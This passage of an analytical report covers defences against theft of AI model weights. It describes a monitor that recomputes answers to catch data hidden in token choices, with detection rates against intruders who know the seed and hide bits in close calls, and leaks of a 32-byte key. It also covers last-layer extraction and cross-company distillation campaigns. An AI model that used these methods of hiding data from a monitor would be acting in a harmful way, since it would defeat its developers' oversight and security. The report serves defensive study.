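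The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the risk that they have underestimated how often honest servers produce mismatches. So the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, as long as the model, the software and the mix of questions stay the same.

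Counting mismatches alone would not work, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. The monitor therefore separately tracks mismatches that were not close calls, since rounding rarely causes them.

The researchers tested this on four models with simulated sequences of 250 answers. They detected every intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can see which choices are close calls and hide data only there. These intruders were harder to detect:

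| Model | Hidden data per token | Share detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 bits | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 bits | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 bits | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 bits | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 bits | 0% |

The tests produced no false alarms. The two models with the worst detection rates use only some of their weights for each token, and they produced three to four times as many mismatches as the others even on honest servers. Many large models share this design, but four models are too few to show that it caused the problem.

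Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' classification of tokens. It raised an alarm on almost every honest sequence and missed all the intruders who didn't know the seed. However, Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified when to raise an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise one at the first token rated dangerous. The result shows that this rule works badly, but it doesn't show that recomputing answers works badly.

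Even the undetected intruders would have had trouble stealing a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, the thief with 200,000 accounts would need about 60 years to copy the GPT-4-sized model, even after compressing it to 1/32 of its size. But leaking a 32-byte key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to read it. Neither a traffic cap nor this monitor reliably stops such keys from leaking, so a developer has to keep them off the inference server whenever possible.

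### What the answers themselves reveal

An outsider can learn about a model from the answers the service sends them, without breaking into anything. Neither encryption nor secret sharing prevents this, because the customer has to receive a readable answer even if the weights stay divided among several servers throughout the calculation. Recomputing the answers to check them doesn't help either, since every token is the one the model should have produced.

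Sometimes a model's answers reveal some of its weights. Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact last layer of a language model through its public interface. The last layer is unusually exposed because it produces the scores from which the service picks each token. It is also small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 input values, it would contain a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. Services can make such attacks harder by withholding the scores or making them less precise, as Rinberg and colleagues recommend.

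In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers to copy what that model can do. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns that query models such as Claude and Gemini millions of times. Distillation is also a normal research technique that companies often use on their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against its terms.

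In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reportedly spread their requests over many accounts and sent them through resellers that hid where the requests came from. Stolen access keys could serve the same purpose.

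Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the request logs belong to the AI companies and the services that passed on the requests. It is unclear how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development. Brown and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. Both could be true, since a company can save time and money without matching the model it copies.

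A traffic cap designed to protect weights would hardly affect distillation. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, far less than a terabyte of weights, and they leave the data centre as ordinary answers to paying customers. Services therefore have to look for suspicious customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

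The agencies recommend that companies check identities more strictly and share information with each other. They also suggest giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them, to make the answers less useful for training. However, an honest customer whose automated program runs all night could be mistaken for a distiller and pay for worse answers without knowing why.
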